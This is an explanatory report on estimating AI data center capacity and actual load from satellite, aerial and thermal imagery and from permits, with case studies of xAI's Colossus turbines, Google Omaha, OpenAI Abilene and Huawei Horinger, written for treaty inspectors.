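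Gas turbines, which some operators use as their main source of power, have cylindrical exhaust stacks that look like circles from above. Square air filters sit beside them, and the turbines usually stand in rows facing the same way. Backup generators are smaller and mostly burn diesel. They look like long pale boxes in rows along the main building, without the fans that mark cooling units. Battery containers can look much the same, and Colossus has both.

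The number of backup generators gives a rough idea of a site's capacity, since operators often buy enough to power the whole site at peak load. Forty generators of 2.5 MW each would suggest a site of about 100 MW. In the United States, an air-quality permit usually lists the number and size of a site's generators. But Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes far below peak load, increasingly so at the largest AI sites. A site with few generators may therefore still be large, though having many is decent evidence of a large site.

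### Colossus: the grid connection

xAI built Colossus inside a former Electrolux factory. There was no clearing, foundation or roof to date, because the building was there before the data center, so only the cooling and power equipment can show when the site became able to run.

In July 2024 Memphis Light, Gas and Water, the city's utility, published a Google Earth image from April 2023 on which it had marked an existing 8 MW substation northeast of the building and the site of a future 150 MW substation to the northwest. An image from October 19, 2025, shows a third substation to the southeast, about the same size as the northwestern one. The Federation's analyst inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW.

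The utility's figures agree with the imagery. In May 2025 it said that xAI was receiving 8 MW from the old substation and 142 MW from the new one, and that another 150 MW would follow in the autumn, for a total of 300 MW. This is a weaker test of the method than it looks, because the utility had published these figures five months before the date of the image. A substation's size is also only a rough guide to its capacity. Much of the area is empty space that keeps high-voltage parts apart, so two substations of equal size can have quite different ratings.

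The date the new substation began supplying Colossus comes from a press release, not from images. The Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) reports that the first phase of the site reached full operation on May 1, 2025, with 150 MW from the new substation and 150 MW of batteries as backup, and that gas turbines had powered the first phase's chips until the grid connection was ready.

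An inspector who dated the start of Colossus by its new substation would have put it most of a year too late. For most of that time, the site had only 8 MW of visible substation capacity and ran on turbines brought in on trailers. A missing substation rules out grid power at scale, but it doesn't rule out operation unless the inspector has also looked for turbines, including outside the fence.

### Colossus: 35 turbines and no permits

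On March 31, 2025, a photographer flew over Colossus for the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law firm that represents local groups. The center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number*, published in April, reported 35 gas turbines on the site with a combined capacity of 422 MW, about as much as a gas power plant that serves the region. The count came from an aerial photograph, but the Federation's analyst notes that satellite images are sharp enough for the same count.

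xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines on January 3, 2025, and the Shelby County Health Department issued it on July 2, 2025, according to the county permit cited in Pallone (2026), a letter to Elon Musk from the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Wittenberg (2025), in *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*, confirms that no turbine had a permit before then. The Federation's study is therefore wrong that xAI had received permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024. On the day of the flight, xAI had 35 turbines and had applied for a permit for 15 of them, but none was permitted.

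Documents can be wrong about dates as well as permits. Pallone's letter says the number of turbines grew to 35 between June 2025 and March 2026, but the photographs show all 35 already there in March 2025, so the letter seems to be a year off.

County officials and xAI's critics agreed that the turbines had no permits but disagreed about whether the law required any. Fortune (2025) reported that officials cited an exemption allowing the turbines to run for up to 364 days. Patrick Anderson, an attorney at the law center, replied that no such exemption exists for turbines and that more than 364 days had passed in any case. xAI said it took its commitment to the community and the environment seriously.

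Dated images can help establish when the 364 days began and ended, though they can't settle what the law says. According to Pallone's letter, at least 16 turbines were at Colossus by June 12, 2024. If those machines stayed, and if the 364 days started when they arrived, the period ended by June 11, 2025, six days before the law center sent xAI a formal notice that it might sue and three weeks before the permit. A turbine that came later would have had a later deadline. A series of half-metre images could show when each position in the yard was filled, but not whether xAI had swapped one machine for another of the same model.

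In the image from October 19, 2025, the Federation's analyst counted 12 turbines, fewer than before and below the 15 that the permit allows. The analyst concluded that xAI was keeping to its permit and had responded to complaints, but the count supports only the narrower claim that no more than 15 turbines were on the site that day.

Accounts differ on why the other turbines were removed. In its May statement, the Chamber said that the new grid connection had made them unnecessary, that removal would take two months, and that about half of the operating turbines would stay until the next substation was ready in the autumn. The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* says that xAI removed them only after it had its permit. When the permit came out on July 2, the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis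 health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) said that turbines outside its terms were still in use. Images from May to September 2025 could show when the turbines left, but not whether the reason was the grid, the complaints or the permit.

The 12 turbines may not be from the original 35. The permit covers permanent machines with equipment to cut nitrogen oxides, according to the Memphis newspaper Tri-State Defender, and Pallone's letter says that only six of the 15 in the application appeared to be in use already. The NAACP (2025), a civil rights organisation, and another group appealed against the permit on July 16.

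### Which of the Memphis turbines were running

A count of the turbines on the site does not show how many were running, and the local dispute soon turned to that question. The mayor of Memphis said that xAI was using only 15. In April 2025, the law center sent a photographer up in an airplane with a handheld thermal camera, as Gillies describes in *Inside the reporting*. According to the energy news site Gas Outlook, 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off heat.

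The thermal images are strong evidence against the mayor's number. Turbine exhaust is hundreds of degrees hotter than the air, so a running turbine stands out far more clearly than a cooling tower does. A turbine also stays warm for a while after it stops, which might explain one or two of the hot turbines but is unlikely to explain 18. The number running could have been different on another day. The law center had an interest in the outcome because it was preparing a case against xAI, but it published the images for others to examine.

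The thermal images don't show how much power the turbines produced. At full output, 33 machines of average size would have generated about 400 MW, but the published capacity of the whole site was 300 MW. Either many of the turbines were running well below their limit or the site could draw more power than anyone had announced. The first is more likely, because operators like to keep spare machines running in case one fails.

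### Southaven, Mississippi

xAI powered its next data center, Colossus 2, in the same way, from a 114-acre plot across the state line in Southaven. In late January 2026, the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight flew a thermal drone there, taking off from the backyard of a neighbor whose own view was blocked by trees and fences. Floodlight's *A different set of rules* reports that 15 of the 27 turbines were running, none of them with a permit. The reporter had three experts examine the images, including a former head of air enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and obtained emails between xAI's consultants and the state regulator. Those records showed that 18 of the turbines had been in use since at least November.

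The two numbers are compatible because a thermal image shows the machines that are hot at one moment, while the records include every machine used over a longer period. The images alone would have given a minimum for the whole winter.

Nobody disputed that the turbines were running. Mississippi's regulator said that turbines on trailers count as portable under state law and temporarily need no permit. The EPA had written in a January 15 rule that it regards even portable turbines as stationary sources, but it referred Floodlight's questions to local authorities. xAI did not answer. Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* reported that the state approved a permit for 41 turbines in March, but Pallone's letter says that this permit covers a separate, permanent set. The NAACP sued in April. In June the Justice Department intervened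 on xAI's side, arguing that the suit threatened AI innovation and national security.

Floodlight also photographed the Memphis site that January and found some of its 15 permitted turbines running. The Chamber had described the turbines as backup. That may have been accurate, because a severe winter storm had just passed through and the company takes part in a program that cuts its use of grid power when demand is high. Thermal images can't show whether turbines are running for an emergency or for ordinary use, but weather records or the utility's logs might.

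The law center and Floodlight both made their flights during the gap between SatVu's two satellites. Landsat would cover the whole Southaven plot with about 46 measured pixels, which might show that the site was hot but not which machines were running. The only publicly known high-resolution thermal records of either site from those months come from the law center's chartered plane and a Floodlight reporter's drone. An inspector from a rival state would have needed permission to enter the airspace to use either method.

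The lawsuit also produced the company's own dated count of its turbines, which inspectors seldom get. Pallone's letter summarises it. On August 18, 2025, a consultant told the regulator that the plan was for 16 turbines. By August 29 there were 18 on the site, but on September 6 the consultant still described a plan for 17. Nine more arrived between November 30 and January 6. The total rose from 27 to 57 between March 24 and May 9, 2026, and reached at least 60 in June.

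A one-turbine error in a letter to a regulator may be innocent, and a half-metre image from the first week of September would have caught it. The spring increase is a bigger problem for anyone working with archives, because thirty turbines arrived in 46 days. An inspector with sharp images only from mid-March and mid-May would know that the number had doubled, but not how long the extra power had been available. A two-month window is often good enough for dating buildings, but not for dating turbines on trailers.

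The number of megawatts per turbine also varied a great deal. The figure for 27 turbines comes from Earthjustice's *NAACP Threatens Lawsuit Over xAI’s Unpermitted Gas Turbines in Mississippi*, the figure for 35 from the law center, and the other two from Pallone's letter.

| Site and date | Turbines | Stated capacity | Average per turbine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis, June 2024 | At least 16 | 105 MW | 6.6 MW |
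| Memphis, spring 2025 | 35 | 422 MW | 12.1 MW |
| Southaven, early 2026 | 27 | Up to 495 MW | 18.3 MW |
| Southaven, June 2026 | At least 60 | At least 1,445 MW | 24.1 MW |

An analyst who multiplied the 27 turbines at Southaven by the average capacity per turbine at Memphis from spring 2025 would have estimated 326 MW, about a third too low. The turbine model is worth identifying first, either by measuring the machines in the image and matching them to a manufacturer's model or by finding a permit application or court filing that names it.

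## Estimating the largest possible load and what ran on it

Power supply and cooling equipment both limit a data center's load. Cooling equipment is often easier for an outsider to measure than the power supply, because most operators put it outdoors, on the roof or beside the halls. A site that can shed 100 MW of heat can't draw much more than 100 MW for long. Epoch AI's method uses this limit to estimate capacity from a sharp optical image.

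### From fans to megawatts

The method has six steps.

1. Identify the type of cooling unit, usually a cooling tower or an air-cooled chiller.
2. Count the units and the fans on each one.
3. Measure the diameter of the fans and the floor space of the unit.
4. Estimate how much heat a unit of that type and size can shed, in megawatts.
5. Multiply by the number of units and divide by the "cooling overhead" to get the IT power at full capacity.
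6. Multiply the IT power by the peak PUE to get the total facility power.

For the fourth step, Epoch AI collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted curves that predict cooling capacity from features visible from above. The curve for air-cooled chillers uses the number of fans, and cooling towers have a separate curve.

The fifth step includes overhead because the cooling plant also removes heat from power supplies and lighting, so its capacity is somewhat larger than the IT power. The peak PUE in the sixth step is the ratio of total capacity to IT capacity, whereas ordinary PUE compares average energy use over a period. Peak PUE is usually a little higher than ordinary PUE because cooling needs the most power on the hottest days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the giant cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other operators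 unless it has better evidence. Google's average PUE in 2025 was 1.09.

Measuring fans requires very sharp images. At a resolution of 30 centimetres, a fan 5.5 metres across spans about 18 pixels, and misplacing its edge by one pixel changes its measured area by about 11 percent. At half a metre, the same error changes the area by almost 20 percent. Chiller fans are only about a metre across, so analysts count them instead of measuring them.

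An analyst can also count the same heat twice by including both water-cooled chillers and cooling towers, because the chillers pass their heat to the towers, which release it outside. The Federation of American Scientists notes that water-cooled chillers are generally indoors. Where they stand outside, the analyst should count only the towers.

### A worked example: Google's site in Omaha

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model estimates their combined capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower and 15 MW per fan.

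A permit document for the site gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By an industry convention, three gallons per minute make one "cooling tower ton", which is 15,000 British thermal units per hour, or 4,396 watts. The conversion is therefore:

144,480 / 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 W = about 212 MW

The two results differ by less than one percent, but this supports the model less strongly than it appears to. The permit gives only a flow of water, so the heat figure depends on the convention's assumption that the towers cool the water by ten degrees Fahrenheit (5.6°C). Epoch AI also tuned its model on the sites for which it had reference figures, so if Omaha was one of them, some of the agreement comes from the tuning.

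The next step is to divide by the cooling overhead. Epoch AI's methodology gives no value for it, but the definition of the overhead limits its range. Cooling capacity lies between IT power and total facility power, so the overhead must be between 1 and the peak PUE, which is 1.2 for Google.

| Cooling overhead | IT power | Total facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 210.5 MW | 253 MW |
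| 1.1 | 191 MW | 230 MW |
| 1.2 | 175 MW | 210.5 MW |

The missing value matters little, since the middle row is within about 10 percent of the other two. The result differs much more from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the site's entry in Epoch's public directory, which lists 79 MW of IT power per building. That is less than half the lowest figure in the table, and neither the entry nor the methodology explains the difference.

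Operators install spare towers to allow for repairs, but five of seven towers could still remove 150 MW of heat. A smaller drop in water temperature would explain the difference only if the water cooled by little more than 2°C, far less than towers normally achieve. Google may have sized the towers for later, hotter chips, the towers may serve other buildings, or the building in the image may not be typical of the site. An inspector estimating the largest possible load should keep the higher figure until someone explains the lower one.

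### How large the errors are

Epoch AI reports that its estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity. Where it had another reference, such as an estimate of IT power from the number of chips, the model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value. The largest errors were bigger before Epoch AI tuned the model on those same references, so this range probably makes the model look more accurate than it is. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that 80 percent of IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

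Suppose an agreement limits data centers to 100 MW of IT power. If overestimates and underestimates are equally common, there is a 10 percent chance that a site's true capacity is more than 1.4 times the estimate. An inspector therefore needs an estimate of 71 MW or less to be 90 percent sure that a site is under the limit, and 140 MW or more to be equally sure that it is over. For estimates in between, such as 110 MW, the inspector needs other evidence.

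The specifications leave room for larger errors. Epoch AI warns that actual cooling capacity can be as much as twice or half what the model predicts, depending on the conditions under which the unit runs, though it has not seen errors that large in practice. Jacobs, in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center boom*, attributes this uncertainty to fan speed, which a still image doesn't show. A faster fan moves more air past the same coils. Air temperature matters too, because a chiller sheds heat more easily in colder air.

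Mistaking one type of cooling unit for another can distort the estimate more than any of this. Epoch AI's cooling tower model gave 1.5 GW for a building at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers, which blow air over coils and evaporate no water. The difference is large because evaporation absorbs so much heat. Warming a kilogram of air by ten degrees Celsius removes about 10 kilojoules, and evaporating ten grams of water into it removes another 24.

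The estimate for Fairwater was so high that it was clearly wrong, but the same mistake at a smaller site might have produced a believable number. A winter image can help distinguish cooling towers from dry condensers, because towers often give off visible vapor in cold weather and dry condensers never do. Air permits can also help, as the Omaha permit did by describing the towers.

This method does not work for some buildings. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has a standard building design with no obvious cooling fans outside, yet these buildings can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch AI leaves them out of its cooling model. It expects the design to become less workable as chips draw more power in the same space, but an inspector looking back at 2025 will still come across it. The substation and backup generators may be the only visible signs of such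 a building's capacity.

Estimating capacity in several ways is the best protection against all of these errors. Epoch AI had six sources for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, some reporting power capacity directly and others based on the site's cooling and chip models. The resulting estimates of total facility power ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives the IT power as 103 MW per building, which implies a peak PUE of about 1.43, close to the default of 1.4.

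The directory entry also records a matching figure from Oracle, which owns the chips, but it may not be independent confirmation. In September 2026, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, representing 618 MW. That is exactly six times the 103 MW per building that Crusoe, the site's developer, had already reported, so Oracle may simply have multiplied Crusoe's figure. If several of the six sources repeat one company's design figure, they provide less evidence than six independent sources would.

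### Why cooling capacity is a ceiling on load

Cooling capacity sets a maximum for the load but no minimum. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* notes that its chart shows capacity, not actual draw, and that facilities may not always run at full capacity. This distinction is easily lost when others report the figures. Jacobs, relying on Epoch AI's analysis, writes that a Meta complex in Ohio "draws roughly 691 megawatts".

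Epoch AI at first judged that two buildings at Abilene were probably running in full on September 26, 2025, but it now says in its directory that only Building 1 was. The image from that day shows trucks and construction equipment still around Building 2, and a filing with a Texas state agency gave December 24 as the expected completion date for that building's data halls. Counting both buildings as running would have put the site's IT power at 206 MW, twice what Epoch AI now thinks was operating.

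A site's largest possible load is the lower of the limits set by its cooling and its electricity supply. In September 2025, Abilene had a finished 200 MW substation, a 1 GW substation under construction, and five gas turbines in place with five more on the way. Epoch AI wrote that the 200 MW substation was enough for the first two buildings. But it also estimated that each building needs 147 MW at full load, or 294 MW for both, so the turbines would have had to supply the other 94 MW. An inspector who counted only the cooling capacity could have overstated what the site could run that autumn.

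A ceiling based on visible cooling equipment can be too low. Manufacturers usually rate this equipment for hot weather, so in winter it may remove more heat than its rated capacity. Operators can also bring in rented chillers on trailers, much as xAI did with turbines in Memphis. If a building releases heat through a river or an underground pipe, the number of fans doesn't limit its load. The count also applies only to the date of the image. If the equipment stayed in place once it arrived, the first sharp image after the disputed quarter shows the most equipment the site could have had during that quarter.

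An estimate of a site's largest possible load is most useful for clearing the site of suspicion. If a state says that a data center could not have held a large training run, and its cooling could support only 5 MW, the inspector can accept the claim without knowing how heavily the machines were used. If the cooling could support 200 MW, the estimate shows only that a violation was possible.

### From power to chips

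An agreement on AI will probably limit computing, so analysts have to convert a site's power into a number of chips. They divide the IT power by the power of a single chip and by an overhead factor. For Nvidia's GB200 system, Epoch AI uses a factor of 1.74 to cover processors, memory and networking, so a chip rated at 1 kW accounts for 1.74 kW of IT power. Analysts who know the number of chips can instead estimate the IT power by multiplying that number by the server power per chip, and then by 1.14 for other IT equipment.

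Crusoe's figures for Abilene provide a check. The company disclosed that each building would hold 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Nvidia rates the version in the GB200 system at about 1.2 kW. Multiplying 50,000 by 1.2 kW and by 1.74 gives 104 MW, close to the 103 MW that Crusoe reported. Epoch AI considers estimates based on chip counts more trustworthy than those based on cooling, but chip counts are harder to get.

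Where nobody has disclosed a site's chips, Epoch AI infers them from the site's owner and opening date. It keeps a separate estimate of which company owns which chips and assumes chips enter service one quarter after their sale. For example, it would assign Nvidia B200s to a Microsoft data center that opened by the second quarter of 2025, and a mix of two generations of Google's TPU chips to a Google site that began running in early 2026.

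The last step is to convert the chips to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI takes each chip's theoretical peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that it believes most leading AI developers use for training, and divides it by the H100's speed of 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second. Nvidia advertises twice that speed, but its figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros in the data. Epoch AI says most large training runs don't use sparsity.

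Two sites with the same power can differ greatly in computing capacity. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates, including those in *Huawei Horinger* and *Alibaba Zhangbei*.

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Per megawatt | Chips (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Zhangbei | 169 MW | 32,000 | 190 | Nvidia H20 |
| Huawei, Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 | Huawei Ascend 910C and 910B |
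| Google, Omaha, Building 1 (2024) | 79 MW | 40,000 | 510 | Google TPU |
| OpenAI, Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 | Nvidia B200 and B300 |
| Google, Omaha, Building 3 (2026) | 79 MW | 111,000 | 1,410 | Google TPU |

The highest figure for computing capacity per megawatt is more than seven times the lowest, so a wrong guess about chips matters far more than the usual error in power. Google's two Omaha buildings have the same estimated power, but the newer one has almost three times the computing capacity. Images can date the buildings, but the rest of the difference comes from Epoch AI's assumptions about which chips Google had at the time.

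The method also depends on knowing who owns the site. If a state has hidden a data center behind a shell company, an inspector can't look up what that company usually buys, and smuggled chips would be missing from the sales records. Even when the owner is known, the reasoning can be circular. For example, Epoch AI's estimate of the chips xAI owns comes from its analysis of xAI's data centers. Epoch AI says it avoids this by using only the independent parts of its ownership data.

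An upper limit on a site's power and a guess about its chips give an upper limit on its computing. At Horinger, 81,000 H100-equivalents could perform 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second, or at most about 1.3 × 10^27 in a 91-day quarter. Real training runs operate well below theoretical peak speed, and the site may not have been running for the whole quarter.

### AI or other computing

Cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation distinguish a data center from a warehouse, but sites that store photographs or process bank payments have them too. AI servers pack far more power into each rack, so a building with an unusual amount of cooling for its floor area is a better candidate for AI than one with little.

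Epoch AI used this reasoning at Horinger, where builders began clearing land for three zones at the same time. The West and South zones later got cooling on the scale of AI work, but the North Zone did not, so Epoch AI doesn't count its capacity as AI computing. The lack of dense cooling is a good reason to rule out the North Zone, but dense cooling at the other two zones doesn't prove that they ran AI, since scientific supercomputers and cryptocurrency mines such as the one at Rockdale also give off a lot of heat from a small area.

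The Federation observes that open foundations sometimes reveal the planned rows of server racks, which may help identify the hardware if the hall's power is known. Suppose an image from the weeks before the roof went on shows the floor of a 5 MW hall, the size that Khazna announced for Ajman. One rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws about 130 kW, so the hall could power about 38 of them, and marks for only two or three rows would suggest AI. Ordinary racks draw about 10 kW each, so the hall could power 500 of them, and marks for 25 long rows would suggest ordinary servers.

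This is still weak evidence. Builders pour a floor a year or more before the servers arrive, and the owner may change its plans for them. AI racks can also stand far apart or share a hall with storage and networking equipment. Marks on a slab may be pipe trenches. The inference would be stronger if a floor plan in a building permit matched it.

A site that certainly runs AI may not be devoted to a single training run. Epoch AI points out that operators may divide a facility among several users or run many jobs at once. The user's identity is also often uncertain, because AI companies rent computing from cloud providers under contracts that are often secret. Epoch AI's directory labels Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site "speculative".

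### Huawei's Horinger campus

Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia is harder to assess than Omaha or Abilene because American sites have air permits and investor calls, while Huawei discloses much less. Huawei is China's largest developer of AI chips, and the campus is one of the country's largest AI data centers. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it has up to 286 MW of IT capacity for AI and about 7 percent of the computing power of xAI's Colossus 2.

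According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish news account of the study, Epoch AI counted the cooling units and measured their size to estimate how much heat they could remove, then used that to work out the power. The 286 MW covers four buildings, three of them already in operation.

Epoch AI estimated when each building began operating partly from signs that its fans were turning. Satellites often record the colors of an image a fraction of a second apart, so a moving fan blade is in a different place in each color and leaves colored streaks. Building 1 had such streaks on June 11, 2025. On March 5, 2026, vapor hung over some of Building 1's towers but not over those of Building 4, which still had a crane above it. The weather was the same at both, so Building 4's towers were probably idle or nearly so. By May 12, Building 4 had streaks on its fans and cars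 parked in front, and Epoch AI counted it as operational. Building 5 followed on August 18.

These signs show that the cooling plant was on, but not how hard the servers were working, and fans also turn during tests. Yet the directory's figure for the site's IT power rises from 42 MW to 87 MW on the day Building 4 appears to be running. The racks probably filled over weeks or months, and the building could have started on any of the 68 days between the March and May images.

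Much of the estimate came from somewhere other than imagery.

| Question | Evidence | From images? |
|---|---|---|
| When did construction start and finish? | Dated images; for Building 2, a local government notice of a completion filing around September 23, 2026 | Mostly |
| How much heat can the site shed? | Number and size of the cooling units | Yes, through the cooling model |
| Which buildings are running? | Streaks on fans, vapor, parked cars | Yes |
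| How full are the racks? | A reported occupancy rate of about 76 percent | No |
| Which chips, and how many? | Estimated sales of Huawei's chips, with a delay for installation | No |
| Is the work AI? | Density of cooling; Huawei's documents on its "hypernode" servers | Partly |

Epoch AI says that it multiplies each building's capacity by a 76 percent occupancy rate. Applying that rate to 286 MW gives 217 MW, almost exactly the 216 MW that its directory expects once the fourth building is running. The 170 MW it lists for the three buildings in operation must therefore be an estimate of what the occupied racks can use. The full capacity of those three buildings would be about 224 MW, which an inspector should use as the ceiling. The 76 percent is an average for the wider district, the Horinger New Area, and Huawei's own halls could be fuller or emptier.

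The cooling estimate of 286 MW lies between the two cross-checks Xataka reports, 304 MW from the substation and 230 MW from the backup generators. Xataka doesn't make clear whether the substation and generator figures refer to IT power or to the whole facility. If they refer to the whole facility, the substation could support only about 217 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4, and electricity would limit the site before cooling did.

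The evidence that Horinger does AI work is fairly good, but the best of it comes from Huawei. Huawei's documents indicate that the campus has hypernode servers, which link many chips into one system and are designed mainly for training and running large models. Cottier and Bye conclude that a large part of the campus specializes in AI, but that it probably serves many kinds of users. Without Huawei's publications about its servers, the main evidence would be the density of cooling.

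The chip count is the part of the estimate that depends most on assumptions. Xataka gives it as about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 1.5 kW of IT power per chip. By Huawei's own figures, the 910C has about 76 percent of the performance of an H100, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* puts it at a third of the performance of a Blackwell chip. This lower performance explains why Horinger has about 18 percent of Colossus 2's IT power but only 7 percent of its computing power.

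If Huawei had filled the same 170 MW with the Nvidia H20s that Epoch AI expects at Zhangbei, the site would have about 32,000 H100-equivalents. With the chips used at Abilene, it would have about 210,000. The buildings and cooling towers could look identical with any of the three kinds of chip. Because Huawei announced the campus publicly, it is safe to assume that it used its own chips, so 81,000 is a reasonable estimate. If a site's owner were trying to hide something, an inspector would need purchase records or a look inside the racks to choose among these numbers.

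## Reading heat as a sign of load

Thermal images are needed to learn how much power a site actually drew, since an estimate of capacity shows only how much it could have drawn. An inspector has to work from infrared radiation to surface temperature, then to the heat leaving the site, and finally to the load. The temperature from the first step may be several degrees off. The second step introduces the largest errors, because surfaces at the same temperature can give off very different amounts of heat. The last step is easy, because almost all the electricity becomes heat.

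### From infrared to brightness temperature

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and hotter surfaces give off more. For a perfect emitter, the Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the total power per square metre as E = σT⁴, where T is the temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273) and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 27°C, or 300 K, that comes to 459 watts per square metre, and each further degree adds about 6 watts.

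A satellite sensor collects this radiation in a narrow band of wavelengths. Software on the ground calculates the brightness temperature, which is the temperature at which a perfect emitter would send the sensor the same amount of radiation. The brightness temperature differs from the surface's actual temperature because real surfaces are imperfect emitters and the air between the surface and the sensor alters the radiation.

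Emissivity is the fraction of a perfect emitter's radiation that a real surface gives off, and an opaque surface with low emissivity reflects much of the radiation that falls on it. *Component-wise Power Estimation of Electrical Devices Using Thermal Imaging* (Herglotz, Grosche and colleagues, 2021) gives the radiation leaving a surface as E = εσT⁴ + (1 − ε)E_in, where ε is the emissivity and E_in is the radiation arriving from the surroundings. It lists plastic at close to 1 and polished iron at about 0.2. A roof's surroundings are mostly sky, and a clear night sky is very cold in the infrared. By this formula, a bare metal duct at 37°C with an emissivity of 0.2, under a sky that radiates like a surface at −9°C, would look as if it were at about 2°C.

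Even painted surfaces cause errors. If an analyst assumes an emissivity of 0.95 for a 27°C roof whose true emissivity is 0.90, the estimated temperature is about 1.5 K too low under the same sky.

The air between the roof and the satellite, mostly its water vapor, absorbs part of the roof's thermal radiation and emits some of its own. If the air lets 70 percent through, equipment that is 10 K warmer than the roof beside it looks only about 7 K warmer. This loss of contrast is greatest at humid sites such as Ajman.

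Uncorrected images can still show which places are warmer than others. *HeatMat* (2026), which models how building materials affect heat in cities, compared a simulation of part of Detroit at midday on July 27, 2024, with a Landsat image from the same time. The warm and cool areas matched well, but the absolute temperatures did not. *HeatMat* attributes the difference to the Landsat data, which had not been corrected for atmospheric effects or emissivity, though errors in the simulation could have contributed.

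The US Geological Survey publishes a corrected version of Landsat's thermal data, which an inspector should normally use. But the correction takes emissivity from a global map based on ASTER images from 2000 to 2008, adjusted for changes in vegetation. For a data center built in 2024, it may therefore rely partly on the emissivity of the field that was there before.

### Wavelength, sunlight and season

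Mid-wave sensors such as HotSat's are more sensitive to small temperature differences than long-wave sensors such as Landsat's. Near 27°C, one kelvin of warming raises the radiation a surface emits by about 4 percent at 4 micrometres and about 1.5 percent at 11 micrometres. But the surface emits only about one-thirteenth as much radiation at 4 micrometres as at 11, and reflected sunlight can mask that emission. At midday, a roof that reflects a fifth of the sunlight at 4 micrometres reflects roughly three-quarters as much radiation as it emits at that wavelength. At 11 micrometres, reflected sunlight is negligible.

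Sunlight also heats surfaces, which affects both kinds of sensor. A dark roof on a summer afternoon can be 30 K hotter than the air, enough to hide a row of cooling units that are only 10 K hotter. At night there is no reflected sunlight and thin roofs cool quickly, but asphalt and concrete can stay warm until dawn, so the hours just before sunrise are best. Landsat's night passes come at about 10 p.m. The WMO lists HotSat-2's orbit as crossing the equator at noon and midnight, and its midnight images will be much more useful than its noon ones.

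Cooling towers stand out more in winter because of how they shed heat. The season makes less difference for air-cooled units, since they warm the air by a similar amount at any temperature.

### Where the heat leaves

Inside a data hall, air or water carries heat from the servers to cooling units outdoors. Very little passes through the insulated roof. If a roof of 20,000 square metres lets through 0.2 watts per square metre for each kelvin of difference, and the hall is 10 K warmer than the air outside, the roof leaks 40 kW, which is 0.04 percent of a 100 MW load. On a clear night the roof may be colder than the air, and it will look much the same in a thermal image whether the hall is full or empty.

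Nearly all of the 100 MW leaves through the cooling units. If they are air-cooled and the air comes out 12 K warmer than it went in, the airflow follows from the heat capacity of air, about 1,005 joules per kilogram per kelvin:

100,000,000 W / (1,005 × 12) = about 8,300 kg of air per second

The airflow is about 6,900 cubic metres a second. If the air leaves at 6 metres a second, the fan openings must total 1,150 square metres, or almost 1,500 fans, each a metre across.

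The satellite mostly detects the coils, grilles, fan blades and casings that this hot air warms on its way out, because the air itself is nearly transparent at the wavelengths that thermal sensors use. Warming 1,000 square metres of these surfaces by 10 K makes them radiate about 60 kW more. If a cooling unit sheds 1.5 MW and covers 30 square metres, 1,000 square metres of units shed about 50 MW. The extra radiation is then about a thousandth of the heat, and the analyst has to infer the rest.

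Transformers provide a second sign of load that doesn't depend on the cooling plant. A large transformer usually wastes less than one percent of the power it carries, but the waste heat collects in an oil-filled tank that can get tens of degrees hotter than the air. Losses in the core are constant whenever the transformer is live. Losses in the windings grow with the square of the current, so at half load they are a quarter of what they are at full load. A faintly warm tank therefore suggests that the site had power, and a hot one suggests that it was using a lot.

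A transformer's oil takes hours to warm up or cool down, so a single thermal image gives an inspector evidence of the load over the previous few hours. However, many transformers have fans that switch on when they get hot, which can make the load look lower than it was, and the substation may also supply neighboring sites.

### Why cooling towers look cool

Cooling towers can look cool at high load because most of their heat leaves in vapor. Suppose each kilogram of air gains 30 kilojoules passing through a tower and leaves saturated with vapor. The table compares a hot day with a cold one, and a tower with an air-cooled unit that adds the same heat to the air.

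| Outside air | Air leaving a cooling tower | Air leaving an air-cooled unit |
|---|---|---|
| 30°C, 50% humidity | About 29°C | About 60°C |
| 0°C, 80% humidity | About 13°C | About 30°C |

On the hot day, the tower's exhaust is slightly cooler than the air around it, although the tower releases as much heat as on the cold day. Cold air can hold little vapor, so in winter more of the heat warms the air instead of evaporating water.

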